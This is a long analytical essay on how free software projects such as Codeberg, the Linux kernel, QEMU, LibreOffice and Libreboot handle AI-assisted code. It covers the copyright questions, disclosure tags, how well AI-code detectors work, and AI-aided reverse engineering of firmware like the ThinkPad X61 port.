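Even if the LLM has copied nothing, the code may have no copyright owner in the United States. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing the AI system that made it as the author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court agreed that a work needs a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

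Free software licences depend on copyright. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), is a "copyleft" licence, which lets anyone change and share the code but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code under the same terms. Companies have to comply because copying the code without the licence's permission would infringe the author's copyright. If nobody holds the copyright to a purely AI-generated driver, a manufacturer could take it from a free firmware project and put it into proprietary firmware without publishing the source code.

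The free project's own users would keep their freedom to read, change and share the driver, and the handwritten code around it would stay protected. But the project could demand less of others as the share of generated code grows. Codeberg's post describes a more aggressive version as "license laundering", in which someone has an LLM regenerate copyleft code from its training data so that it appears to come without obligations.

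The courts in the Thaler case never had to decide how much a person must contribute to hold copyright, because Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. Another firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), notes that the Supreme Court could still take up the requirement of human authorship in a later case. Code that an LLM writes alone after a one-line request probably has no copyright in the United States. A programmer who plans the work, chooses among the model's suggestions and rewrites parts of them has a much better claim, at least to those parts. Codeberg's phrase "unclear copyright status" is fair, though it describes some AI-assisted projects much better than others.

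### Whether contributors can take on the risk

Projects that accept AI-assisted code usually answer that the contributor is responsible for it. At coreboot, for example, contributors vouch for their right to submit the code by signing the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

*Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools* (Cullmann, 2025) quotes a May 2025 thread in which KDE's developers argued about a similar point. Justin Zobel wrote that a contributor who can't name the licences of the code behind an LLM's output risks infringing someone's rights, and that KDE could end up in court. Another developer expected courts to treat training on copyrighted code as fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. But even if training a model on a program is fair use, a user may still infringe copyright by publishing a long passage of that program that the model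 has reproduced.

Zobel's objection is hard to answer. Someone who copies code from a website can look up its licence, whereas someone who gets the same code from an LLM has no practical way to find out where it came from. Contributors can sign the DCO in good faith and still be wrong. The signature helps a project show that it took care, but the project would still have to remove the code.

AI companies' terms of service don't resolve the copyright problems with generated code. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many free software projects, reviewed such terms in August 2026. Amazon treats the output of its coding assistant as the user's own, and Anthropic assigns any rights it has in the output to customers who use Claude through Google's cloud. But a company can't transfer a copyright held by someone else whose code was in the training data, or create one where the law recognises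 none. Some paid plans include an indemnity, a promise by the provider to cover certain legal claims, but a volunteer project that receives a paying customer's patch shouldn't assume that it is covered too.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects and enforces the GPL, advises against hasty conclusions about whether LLMs ruin copyleft, because many legal questions remain open. In its 2026 recommendations, the charity asks the community to support people who reject LLMs outright and to be kind to contributors who use them.

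For a small project without lawyers, refusing code of uncertain origin is a reasonable precaution. The legal risk is hard to estimate, and neither Codeberg's post nor Asahi Linux's policy mentions a lawsuit against a free software project over AI-generated code. Libreboot would also gain less from the precaution than a project that writes most of its own code, because it distributes coreboot's AI-generated code either way.

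### Whether anyone can tell

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, sharply criticized Codeberg's rule two days after the vote closed. In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) asks what "mostly" means in a project under active development and who could still tell. He could not reliably say what percentage of many of his own recent projects was AI-written.

If a person writes 6,000 lines of a program and an LLM writes 4,000, the program is 40 per cent AI-generated by a simple count, and Codeberg accepts it. The LLM might then rename variables and rearrange loops in 2,000 of the handwritten lines without changing what the code does. If those lines now count as AI-written, the share rises to 60 per cent and the project breaks Codeberg's rule. If the lines are instead credited to whoever had the ideas, the share stays at 40 per cent.

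Codeberg's guidelines mostly avoid this problem by having moderators look at other things, such as a project's history, community and use of resources. This is workable, but it partly supports Ronacher's point, because moderators would apply a different test from the one in the terms. Ronacher would have preferred either a complete ban or narrow rules against automated spam and excessive use of resources. He wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards lawful free software, and fears that the vague rule will make even projects that comply with it feel unwelcome.

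Jarkko Sakkinen brought Codeberg a borderline case. He had spent five months or more building an operating system by hand, meant to make it easy to run LLMs on one's own machines. The clause in Codeberg's terms doesn't cover it, since a person wrote the code. But under its guidelines, projects "heavily tied" to LLMs may be unwelcome, and the example given is LLM-written tools. SourceHut would reject the project, because DeVault's rule also excludes software that directly enables the use of generative AI.

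Software that recognises AI-generated code would make all these rules easier to apply, but the best results so far are modest. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two variants of a small language model, one on human-written files and one on AI-written files. They then compared the probabilities that the two variants gave each token (a word or a fragment of one) in a test file. A file whose tokens are consistently more probable under the AI-trained variant is likely to contain AI-generated code. They improved on this method by also scoring short blocks of lines in their context.

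They tested the method on 2,541 human-written files and 11,773 files that recent LLMs, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, had written or altered. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the human files, the detector caught an average of 48 per cent of the LLM files. Six older statistical methods caught less than 1 per cent.

The detector's average score combines very different results. Xu and colleagues give a combined score out of 100 for how well it recognises both kinds of file. It scored about 91 when models absent from its training data wrote whole files from a specification. When an LLM had only filled gaps in a handwritten file, the score fell to 50, and labelling every file human would have scored about 40. Many programmers use AI in much the same way, and a bug fix in an existing project also tends to look like a filled gap.

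The detector wrongly flagged only 0.55 to 0.81 per cent of 19,445 files from repositories older than 2022, which predate the widespread use of LLM coding tools.

Coreboot's latest release, which has 1,251 changes, illustrates what such figures would mean for Libreboot. If 250 of the changes involved AI and the detector worked as well as it did on the test files, it would catch about 121 of them, miss 129, and wrongly flag about 10 of the other changes. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second is generous because most patches alter existing files. A maintainer could use such a tool to decide whom to question, but it would be a poor basis for expelling anyone, so Asahi Linux's initial warning is a sensible precaution.

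Measuring whether a project is "mostly" AI-written is harder still, because it means attributing individual lines to a human or an LLM. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, had LLMs replace parts of Python files from before the LLM era, then tested two detectors on them. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.56 on single lines. F1 combines the share of AI-written lines that a detector finds with the share of lines it flags that are AI-written, and a perfect score is 1. Xu and colleagues later reached about 0.63 on the same files. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, likewise judged detectors to be "far below practical usability", particularly on mixed-origin and disguised code.

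These results also count against Ronacher's first alternative, a complete ban, because it forbids the small insertions that detectors miss most often. A complete ban is still clearer than "mostly", since nobody has to work out a percentage.

### Rules that rest on trust

Supporters of bans generally admit all this. DeVault will not use automated detectors or search for hidden AI use, and relies on users to be honest. SourceHut already trusts people who say they can't pay, and lets them use the service for free without proof of income. Users who lie about using AI lose their accounts if SourceHut finds out.

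In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, Jordan Petridis (2026) proposes a total ban for GNOME, another Linux desktop project, and says that nobody can enforce it. GNOME has not adopted the proposal. Petridis wants the rule to tell people what behaviour the project welcomes, arguing that GNOME depends on new volunteers who enjoy making things together and that unpaid review of chatbot output for the benefit of a few corporations won't attract them. Contributors would have to be able to explain their changes and show that they understand the problem. A maintainer can check that in conversation, without knowing how anyone produced the code.

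A participant in the discussion of the Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendations argued that maintainers also can't be certain that a contributor hasn't copied code from an employer or planted a deliberate flaw. They state what they expect, trust people, and remove those who betray that trust. The DCO works the same way, so a project that relies on it can hardly dismiss an AI ban merely because people could lie.

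Still, a ban that rests on trust has a problem that the DCO mostly doesn't. Few programmers want to submit stolen code, but many see nothing wrong with using an LLM. Those who are honest about it will stay away or have their patches rejected, while those who lie will get theirs accepted. As AI use becomes more common, a project will lose more good patches, and its members will have more reason to suspect one another. Codeberg already complains of false accusations in its post.

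Such a rule probably works better when contributors agree with it. In a project like Asahi Linux, where people know the board's view before they join, most may comply without policing. Libreboot's October ban was in a weaker position, since within a month its own founder wanted exceptions.

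## The case for accepting AI-assisted code that a person answers for

Maintainers who accept AI-assisted code usually agree with supporters of bans that nobody can reliably tell how a contributor wrote a patch. They conclude that a project should base its rules on whether the code is good and whether the submitter can explain it and will answer for it, because a project can check those things. A patch does the same harm or good whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The submitter also knows best where the code came from, so the submitter should be responsible for checking it.

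### Coreboot's rule

Coreboot's rule matters more to Libreboot's users than Libreboot's own, because most of the code that sets up their hardware comes from coreboot. Martin Roth added the short statement to the project's documentation in 2025, in a change titled *Add a statement about committer responsibilities*. It requires contributors to comply with the DCO however they produced their contribution. Roth lists both work contracts and generative AI tools as circumstances outside the project's control. A programmer whose employer owns everything they write needs the employer's permission before signing, and one who uses an LLM must be just as sure of their right to submit the output. If a contribution violates someone's rights, coreboot will remove or replace it.

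The statement covers only the right to submit the code. Roth does not ask contributors to disclose that they used an LLM or to show that they understand the result, which leaves quality to the review that every patch goes through. Libreboot therefore receives AI-assisted code from coreboot that this rule does not require anyone to label. EDK2, Libreboot's other main upstream, also accepts such code, as OpenNET reported in November.

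### The Linux kernel's tag

The Linux kernel's developers asked for more than coreboot did, then dropped part of it within months. At their 2025 Maintainers Summit, they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose the tools they used. The developer Sasha Levin promised to document these rules but did not commit to enforcing them, and the resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

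The new rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbid AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because contributors use that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) and only a human can legally do so. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible, sign it and take full responsibility. Contributors must also add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the model version. Ordinary tools such as compilers and text editors need no tag.

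A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested it. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts. Spelling corrections and mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable, are exempt. The kernel has no general ban on AI-assisted patches, but maintainers may treat one like any other patch, ask for extra testing, review it after human-written ones or reject it.

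By July, the tag was in dispute. Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, complained that it turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". In the mailing-list thread on this proposal, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, the kernel's documentation maintainer, Jonathan Corbet (2026), counted 706 tagged changes in an early test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total. Corbet later sought agreement on the shorter tag, and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed abolishing the requirement because the data were unreliable and nobody had a clear use for them. Brauner (2026) suggested letting the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide whether to ask for disclosure.

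The share had doubled by October but was still low. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, carried the tag. At that year's summit, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90 per cent of contributors used LLMs. Some had never read the rule, while others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed, and he worried that a compulsory tag would scare people away from the tools. Corbet wanted the project either to enforce the rule or to drop it, and on 8 October the summit chose to drop it.

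Levin posted the necessary patch the next day. It had still not been merged on 16 October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but by November the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the section on the tag.

The change was smaller than headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) suggest. Levin's patch didn't alter the guidelines on tool-generated content, which ask for openness about tools. Laurent Pinchart (2026) had pointed to these guidelines in July, in reply to Layton's patch. The summit's participants still wanted to know how contributors made their patches, but suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, instead of in the permanent record of each change.

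In October, Pinchart argued that the kernel needed clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that Pinchart should prove he understood his programs by giving up compilers and writing in assembly language, which is close to the processor's instructions. Slashdot reports that Torvalds simply expects kernel developers to "understand what they are doing".

The comparison with compilers is weaker than the principle behind it. A compiler translates code a programmer wrote, and reviewers read the programmer's version. An LLM writes the code that reviewers read, so a contributor can submit it without working out what it does. Torvalds's rule forbids this, but a maintainer still has to notice when it happens.

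### What a downstream project loses without labels

In the July thread, Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model in the tag. If a court ruled against a particular LLM on copyright, developers could find the changes it might have tainted. They could also find a model's changes if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove valuable. Brauner's shorter tag left out the model's name, so it would have served neither purpose well.

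Both uses matter to a downstream project, one that takes in code from upstream. Suppose a court found that a model had reproduced a company's confidential code for setting up memory. With full labels, Libreboot's maintainers could list the affected changes in an afternoon instead of having to ask the authors or compare the code by hand.

Labels could also show whether AI-assisted changes cause more faults than others. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that it will now be hard to tell whether an LLM introduced a given defect. Developers can still trace a defect to the change that caused it and the person who submitted it, which is usually enough to fix it, but without labels they can't compare AI-assisted changes with the rest. In September, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large release candidate, and Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI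 for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether he was right.

The tag could have done so only if people had used it. If AI had a part in a quarter of the 18,533 changes, the tag marked about 41 per cent of the AI-assisted ones. If the share was half, it marked about 20 per cent. The quarter and the half are guesses, but in either case the untagged AI-assisted work would look handwritten. A downstream project that removed every tagged change would mainly have removed the work of contributors who were honest about using AI.

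The cover letter helps the reviewer, who reads it before the code, but it serves downstream projects poorly because it stays on the mailing list when they take the code. A downstream developer who wanted the information would have to find the original discussion of each change.

At the summit, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said one would be handy for deciding whom to spend time helping, according to Linux Stans. For a project that wants handwritten code, such a tag would work better than one that marks AI use. People could still lie, but a contributor who forgot the tag or had never heard of it would no longer appear to have worked without AI.

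The kernel's decision does not directly affect Libreboot, since Libreboot's firmware does not include Linux. But coreboot's statement provides no labels for Libreboot to search for, so the project can reduce AI-generated code only where someone has disclosed it or Libreboot's maintainers happen to recognise it.

### QEMU and LibreOffice

QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, began with a ban that its developers expected to loosen. Daniel Berrangé's 2025 patch, *Define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, barred contributions that maintainers knew or suspected included AI-generated code. According to the patch, the legal questions would eventually be resolved and the tools would mature, so it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax".

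On 29 May 2026, Paolo Bonzini proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI-generated contributions. Bonzini (2026) wrote in *Relax policy on AI-generated contributions* that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain while LLM output was rarely usable on its own, but that better tools had made it harder to justify. The proposal would allow contributors to use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes if they disclosed it, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*.

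Only half of Berrangé's forecast had come true by then. The tools had matured, but the courts had not settled the copyright questions. Bonzini's limits therefore make sense. A mechanical change follows almost entirely from the existing code, which leaves an LLM little room to copy anyone else's work, and a reviewer can read a small bug fix closely. A large new driver would leave more room for copying and be harder to review, and Bonzini's list does not include one.

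Libreboot's exceptions are nearly the opposite of those in QEMU's proposal, which limits the harm that a bad contribution can do. Rowe wants AI-generated code only where users gain a lot from it. Rowe accepts AI for big, difficult jobs, such as replacing one of Intel's blobs, but rejected a small AI-generated fix for ThinkPad support.

The project behind LibreOffice, an office suite, tightened its rules in November, though it can't avoid AI's influence altogether. Saunders points out that it depends on AI-assisted code and can't sensibly ignore security reports, for which people increasingly use LLMs. Some projects have stopped accepting public contributions while they work out what to do about LLMs, but LibreOffice hopes never to do so.

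Its conditions for contributors are mostly stricter than Libreboot's.

| Condition | LibreOffice | Libreboot |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Contributors must get it before using an LLM | None reported, but Rowe favours trusted professionals |
| Disclosure | Required in commits | None reported; Libreboot may take useful code that it merely suspects AI produced |
| Understanding | Contributors must explain every changed line in their own words | Trusted professionals must understand every line |
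| AI-written messages | Banned in commit messages, comments, bug reports and messages to others | No rule reported |
| Scope | No LLMs in certain areas of the code | Reverse engineering that AI greatly speeds up, and work too large for one person |

Libreboot mostly trusts contributors to understand their code, while LibreOffice tests this by requiring them to explain each line in their own words. In doing so, they may discover that they don't understand it. LibreOffice also bans AI-written messages, since a contributor could otherwise ask the LLM for the explanation too. The kernel's developers disagree with LibreOffice about AI-written messages. They instruct AI assistants in their documentation to write a detailed message for each bug fix, and according to Posch, they also use Meta's models to create and edit such messages.

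LibreOffice's disclosure rule also records in the project's history roughly what the kernel's developers had decided, less than seven weeks earlier, to leave out of theirs. Compliance may well be as poor as it was in the kernel, but LibreOffice has one advantage, since a maintainer who has given permission knows which patches should carry a label.

### Whether a signature helps the reviewer

The main objection to all these rules is that someone can generate a patch with an LLM in minutes and sign it in seconds without understanding the code. The signature also gives the reviewer no extra time to read the patch.

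Taking responsibility for code also commits a volunteer to less than it seems to. An employer can make an employee repair code that fails, but a volunteer who signs a patch can disappear the next day, and the project can then do little except distrust that person in future. Coreboot promises to remove or replace code that violates someone's rights, but the remaining contributors would have to write any replacement.

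Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer who supports disclosure, made much the same objection in July. He had told a contributor who was almost certainly sending AI slop that they had lost his trust and would have to rebuild it. Other developers disagreed, and a long, draining argument followed. Stoakes (2026) wrote that maintainers need to be able to dismiss such patches quickly, so that people can't exploit the fact that an LLM can write code faster than a maintainer can review it.

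In the same discussion, Vlastimil Babka argued instead that the tag rule only penalises people who admit to using AI. Maintainers can confront someone about a missing tag, but the person can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. Babka wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers put off whatever looks like slop to them, without fear of seeming irresponsible. Pinchart replied that concealment also has consequences, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more of anyone they catch.

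The kernel's guidelines already give maintainers some of the freedom Babka wanted. If contributors submit changes they can't defend, maintainers may reject the whole series "without detailed review". This is the best answer to the objection about time, since a maintainer can ask one pointed question about a long patch and stop reviewing it if the reply makes no sense. Stoakes's experience suggests that the rule isn't enough if colleagues object when a maintainer uses it.

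The kernel's developers have also tried to move work from the reviewer to the submitter. Under the Linux kernel documentation, an AI assistant that finds a bug must try to build a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, and must write and test a fix. It must state anything it couldn't test, and only a person may send the result. The stated reason is that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". These steps would help even if the submitter understood little, because a maintainer can run the reproducer. But someone who ignores the instructions can still send an untested patch.

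A third reply is to use AI to review the code too. According to Posch, the kernel's developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out made-up findings. AI review may catch mistakes before a human reads the code, but it won't show whether the submitter could fix it next year. It also costs money. The kernel's developers secured funding for Meta's models, while a project like Libreboot would have to find its own.

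Torvalds would also make it harder for newcomers to contribute. LPAR quotes a report by LWN, a news site about Linux development, on the October summit, where he said it was time to stop teaching people how to submit kernel code. He ends each session with an LLM by having it clean up the code for a couple of hours, which a free account doesn't allow. When Corbet asked whether this might shut out bright new developers, Torvalds answered that the project wants only serious developers who have the resources they need. Stoakes also expects newcomers to start with no trust, but says the situation "sucks".

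So maintainers end up judging the person, although the rule was supposed to have them judge only the code. A project with thousands of established developers may be able to accept this. Libreboot, with its few developers and pseudonymous contributors, would have fewer reputations to go by and more to lose by turning strangers away.

Torvalds's own work shows how this arrangement works when the submitter is an expert. In October he posted ten patches for an old problem that slows Linux down when many processors read the same file. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself, according to Slashdot. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order, and raised concerns about the patches' effect on freeing memory. Torvalds handed the work to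 Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

Experts also write race conditions by hand, so the one in Torvalds's patches is weak evidence against AI. He said openly how he had made the patches, and review caught the fault. But other experts had to spend time finding it, and someone other than the submitter now has to finish the code.

Firmware is harder to test. Reviewers can run a kernel filesystem patch on almost any computer, but they need the right mainboard to test code that sets up that board's memory. When they can't run the code, they have to rely on the submitter's account of how it ran on real hardware, so the submitter's honesty and skill matter more than they do for most software.

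## Whether AI-assisted free firmware is better than proprietary firmware

Libreboot's new policy differs most from a full ban when the only free replacement for proprietary firmware was written with AI help. A project with a ban rejects that replacement, so its users keep running the proprietary firmware. Rowe would accept the replacement because users can study and change free code.

This reasoning holds only if the alternative is a proprietary blob. If handwritten free code already exists or will soon be finished, users lose little when a project rejects the AI-assisted version.

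### Intel's Firmware Support Package

The most important blob here is Intel's Firmware Support Package (FSP). Intel keeps secret much of the information programmers need to start its recent processors, and supplies the FSP instead. Coreboot can call the FSP's parts one after another during startup.

FSP-T lets programs store data in the processor's cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip, until main memory works. Coreboot usually does this with its own free code.

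FSP-M sets up main memory, which is the hardest job to replace. It reads the size and speed of each memory module from a small chip on the module. It then "trains" the connection, because electrical signals arrive at slightly different times on different wires. To do this, it writes test patterns, reads them back with various delays and notes which delays work. If a group of wires works at delay settings 20 to 44, for example, 32 is a good choice because it leaves the most room for changes in temperature and voltage.

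FSP-S initialises the rest of the chip, such as its USB and disk controllers. Coreboot can also call the package again shortly before the operating system starts, to lock settings that malware could otherwise change.

Coreboot needs FSP on computers with Intel's Kaby Lake processors because it has no finished free code for setting up their memory. One such computer is the ThinkPad T480, which Libreboot's installation guide dates to 2018. Replacing FSP would remove most of the proprietary code that this laptop's main processor runs during startup, but other proprietary files would remain. Coreboot's documentation page *Lenovo ThinkPad T480/T480s* lists three: the Management Engine firmware, a file for the network port, and the flash descriptor, which divides the flash chip into regions.

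### How free code could replace it

A developer can learn what a blob does by watching it run. SerialICE runs the manufacturer's firmware in an emulator and passes its commands on to the real hardware, so the developer can record every value the firmware writes. The right values depend on which memory modules are installed, so the developer can't just replay the recording and also has to find out how the firmware selects those values. This often means decompiling the firmware, which turns its machine code back into something like source code.

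Angel Pons's free memory code for Haswell processors shows how long this can take. One of the patches, which starts the memory clock, is dated May 2022 in one version and April 2024 in the next, according to *update coreboot/haswell (NRI)*, a change to Libreboot's copy of the series. In 2026, Mate Kukri presented free memory code for Bay Trail, a family of Intel chips more than ten years old. Kukri used SerialICE and a processor emulator, according to August (2026) in *Coreboot Hikes The Bay Trail To DRAM Initialization*, which does not mention AI.

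So people can replace these blobs without AI, but they finish years after the hardware comes out. Meanwhile, Intel keeps producing new chips, and in June coreboot (2026) announced initial support for the next platform, Nova Lake. The best reason for Rowe's exception is that if AI makes reverse engineering much faster, free replacements could arrive while more people still use the machines.

According to Linuxiac, coreboot developers are working to replace FSP on Kaby Lake. They had probably not finished by late September, since OpenNET's summary of coreboot 26.09 doesn't mention the replacement. Rowe suspects that they used AI, but this is unconfirmed, and Linuxiac quotes no statement from them.

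Someone may have already tried to reverse engineer Intel's Firmware Support Package (FSP). rigoletto@ wrote in *Intel FSP reverse engineering*, on a FreeBSD forum, that an article on the subject had disappeared at Intel's request, and took this as a sign that the laptop maker Purism had succeeded or nearly succeeded. This is hearsay, and the guess was too optimistic, since coreboot still needs the package.

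### Heymans's port to the ThinkPad X61

The ThinkPad X61 shows more clearly what AI can contribute. Heymans ported coreboot to it in the spring of 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model. Coreboot already supported the ThinkPads just before and after it, but Heymans knew of no leaked documentation for its chipset, and earlier developers had tried SerialICE without getting a working port. In April, ZImperator (2026) asked about a sibling of the X61 in *Can Thinkpad T61 be librebooted?*, and another forum member answered that it was impossible because coreboot didn't support the chipset family.

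Heymans first tried the model on a downloaded copy of the manufacturer's firmware and bought the laptop only after the results looked good. While the original firmware was still running, Heymans recorded how it had set up the machine, including the contents of the chipset's registers (small storage locations through which software controls a chip). These known good values would be useful for comparison when something failed.

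Heymans then split the firmware into its modules and gave the model direct access to two reverse-engineering programs, Ghidra and Radare2. Ghidra worked better on the memory code, which was probably compiled from Intel's C code, and Radare2 worked better on the older 16-bit code around it. The firmware contained at least three versions of the memory code, one of them probably a cut-down copy for emergencies, and the model kept confusing them.

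In the blog post, Heymans reports that the model needed correction on more than 20 points during the port. Heymans wrote them all down for the post, but lost the paper and had to reconstruct some from memory. The post initially describes the port as working on the first try, after two prompts and a workout at the gym, but Heymans then calls this "a complete lie".

Several of the errors would have been hard for a newcomer to spot. The model gave the memory controller's speed as 666 or 800 million transfers per second, when the right figures were 533 and 666. Its code wrote 32-bit values to 16-bit registers, which can overwrite neighbouring settings. It also did not at first account for a switch in the X61 that hides the memory modules' information chips while the operating system is running.

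Heymans knew the X60 and X200 in detail and so could correct the model. Comparing the port's behaviour with the recorded values exposed many other faults, and Heymans fixed more mistakes while submitting the code to coreboot.

Heymans estimates that the port could have taken three to six months without AI. The experiments began in March and the post appeared on 4 June, so the work took three months at most. These dates don't show how many hours Heymans spent on it, so the time saved is uncertain, but Heymans says that a conventional port would have taken more time than was available. Without AI, the X61 would therefore probably have had no free firmware.

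The port is good evidence that AI helps an expert, but it does little to show that someone without that expertise could do the same. This supports Rowe's condition that a developer who understands the subject must control the process. Kaby Lake is also a harder target. Heymans could draw on free memory code for two closely related chipsets, whereas the T480 uses DDR4 memory and coreboot's free Haswell code handles the older DDR3.

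### ReBIOS and the free alternative to it

ReBIOS is a free replacement for the Compatibility Support Module (CSM), which many UEFI computers once included. A CSM provides the old BIOS interface so that systems such as Windows XP can start. EDK2 no longer includes one. Yang (2025), in the SeaBIOS patch *LegacyBios.h: Import from edk2-stable202311*, identifies the November 2023 version as the last known to have it.

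OpenNET reports that Rowe recommends the project despite its heavy use of AI, citing its professional-looking code and quick bug fixes. These are sensible reasons to trust a project, but they are one developer's impression and don't show that users would otherwise need a proprietary blob.

Libreboot 26.10 already included CSMWrap, as Rowe's release notes show. This free program packages SeaBIOS so that it can run on top of UEFI firmware. SeaBIOS is much older than LLM coding tools. CSMWrap's developers consider it more reliable than manufacturers' own modules, which hardly anyone still tests with old operating systems.

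Because CSMWrap runs outside the firmware, it has to reserve one logical processor for itself, so it can't work on the few UEFI computers that have only one. ReBIOS may still be better for some users, but Libreboot can't defend it by arguing that the alternative is proprietary.

### Whether the replacement copies the blob

Phoenix Technologies used a method known as clean-room design to write a compatible replacement for IBM's BIOS in the 1980s. It kept two groups of engineers apart. One group studied IBM's code and described what it did, and the other wrote new code from the description without seeing the original. If parts of the result resembled IBM's code, Phoenix could show that its programmers hadn't copied them.

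The X61's original firmware is a Phoenix BIOS. In a Hacker News discussion of Heymans's port, the user userbinator was amused by the coincidence, and cited the IBM clones in reply to a remark that US citizens aren't allowed to reverse engineer.

Heymans's method had no such separation. The same model examined the decompiled firmware and helped write its replacement, so it could have carried over the way Intel's programmers organised and expressed their code. Copyright protects that expression but not the code's function, such as setting a register to the value a chip needs. Much of a memory driver consists of such requirements, so even independently written versions will look similar in places. That helps an honest developer but also makes real copying harder to recognise.

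American law doesn't require a clean room. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that Connectix's copying and disassembly of the PlayStation's BIOS were fair use. Connectix did this to write a compatible program, and its finished product contained none of Sony's code. European Union law also allows decompilation for compatibility, under narrower conditions. A clean room mainly provides evidence that the new code is original, and a developer who works without one has to show this in some other way.

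The same is true of a person who decompiles a blob and then writes the replacement alone, so the objection is to a method that people also use without AI. However, an LLM makes the method faster and may leave the developer less aware of which parts of the new code come from the old.

LLMs could also let a volunteer do a clean-room rewrite without a second team. One session could read the blob and describe its behaviour, the volunteer could check the description for copied passages, and a new session without access to the blob could write the code. However, the new session might still reproduce confidential code from the model's training data, as Asahi Linux's board fears might happen with Apple's code. The lack of leaked documents made this less likely for the X61. Developers working on newer Intel chips would have to check whether documents about those chips have leaked.

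### Damage and security

Most serious firmware mistakes stop a computer from starting. Its owner can usually repair it by connecting a programming device to the flash chip and writing the old firmware back, though many people would need help.

Some firmware mistakes could damage the machine. In January 2024, Rowe withdrew all Libreboot firmware for the ThinkPad X201 because the laptop's fan control failed when the Management Engine firmware had been cut down (*ThinkPad X201 support removed from Libreboot*, 2024). Newer ThinkPads had shown no problem with the same change. Generated code did not cause the failure, but the case shows that understanding every line of a patch is not enough. Someone also has to test the patch on each generation of hardware and check the temperature as well as the display.

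Faulty memory settings can be harder to notice. A computer may start normally and then corrupt a file once a week, and its owner may blame the disk. Schaller (2026), who describes work on a film scanner in *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, could compare two drivers by scanning the same negative with each. Firmware developers instead need long memory tests with many different modules. Libreboot 26.10 at least includes the test program MemTest86+ in its boot menu.

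Security faults may cause no symptoms. Intel processors have a System Management Mode, in which firmware can reach all of the computer's memory. The firmware has to lock the memory area it uses for this mode before the operating system starts. If a developer leaves out the lock, the computer still works normally, but malware may be able to hide in that area. A port that starts Linux on the first try could still have this fault.

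Proprietary firmware also has faults. Early T480s came with Thunderbolt firmware that kept writing debugging data to its own flash chip, and coreboot's documentation directs owners to Lenovo's update. Owners depend on the manufacturer for such fixes, but coreboot's developers can look for weaknesses themselves. According to OpenNET, for version 26.09 they audited the code that reads outside data, added checks on the data's size, and made startup halt if System Management Mode fails to initialise.

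Installing free firmware can also mean giving up some protection. coreboot's *Lenovo ThinkPad T470s/T480/T480s/T580/X280* explains that most newer ThinkPads have Boot Guard, which stops a computer from starting with firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Coreboot users get past it on the T480 with a tool called deguard. This gives them control of the machine, but it also lets an intruder with access to the flash chip replace the firmware. AI makes such bypasses easier to find. In August, TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* reported that a Reddit user had disabled the signature check in an HP laptop's firmware with help from Claude Code. But the trade-off on the T480 is the same whether a person or an LLM writes the free firmware.

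A new replacement for FSP may therefore be worse at first for someone who only wants a reliable laptop, because Intel's package has run on far more machines. Until enough people have tested the Kaby Lake code, Libreboot could release it as source only, as it did with the Chromebooks in October. People who value the freedom most could use it immediately, and others could wait.

### How much of the rule the exception leaves

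Libreboot exists to replace proprietary firmware, so a contributor could claim that almost any patch serves that purpose. The exception would then allow nearly everything. To prevent this, the maintainers could ask what would run on the computer if they rejected the patch.

| AI-assisted work | What users would have without it | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaby Lake code, if AI helped write it | Intel's FSP | Yes |
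| X61 port | The manufacturer's BIOS | Yes |
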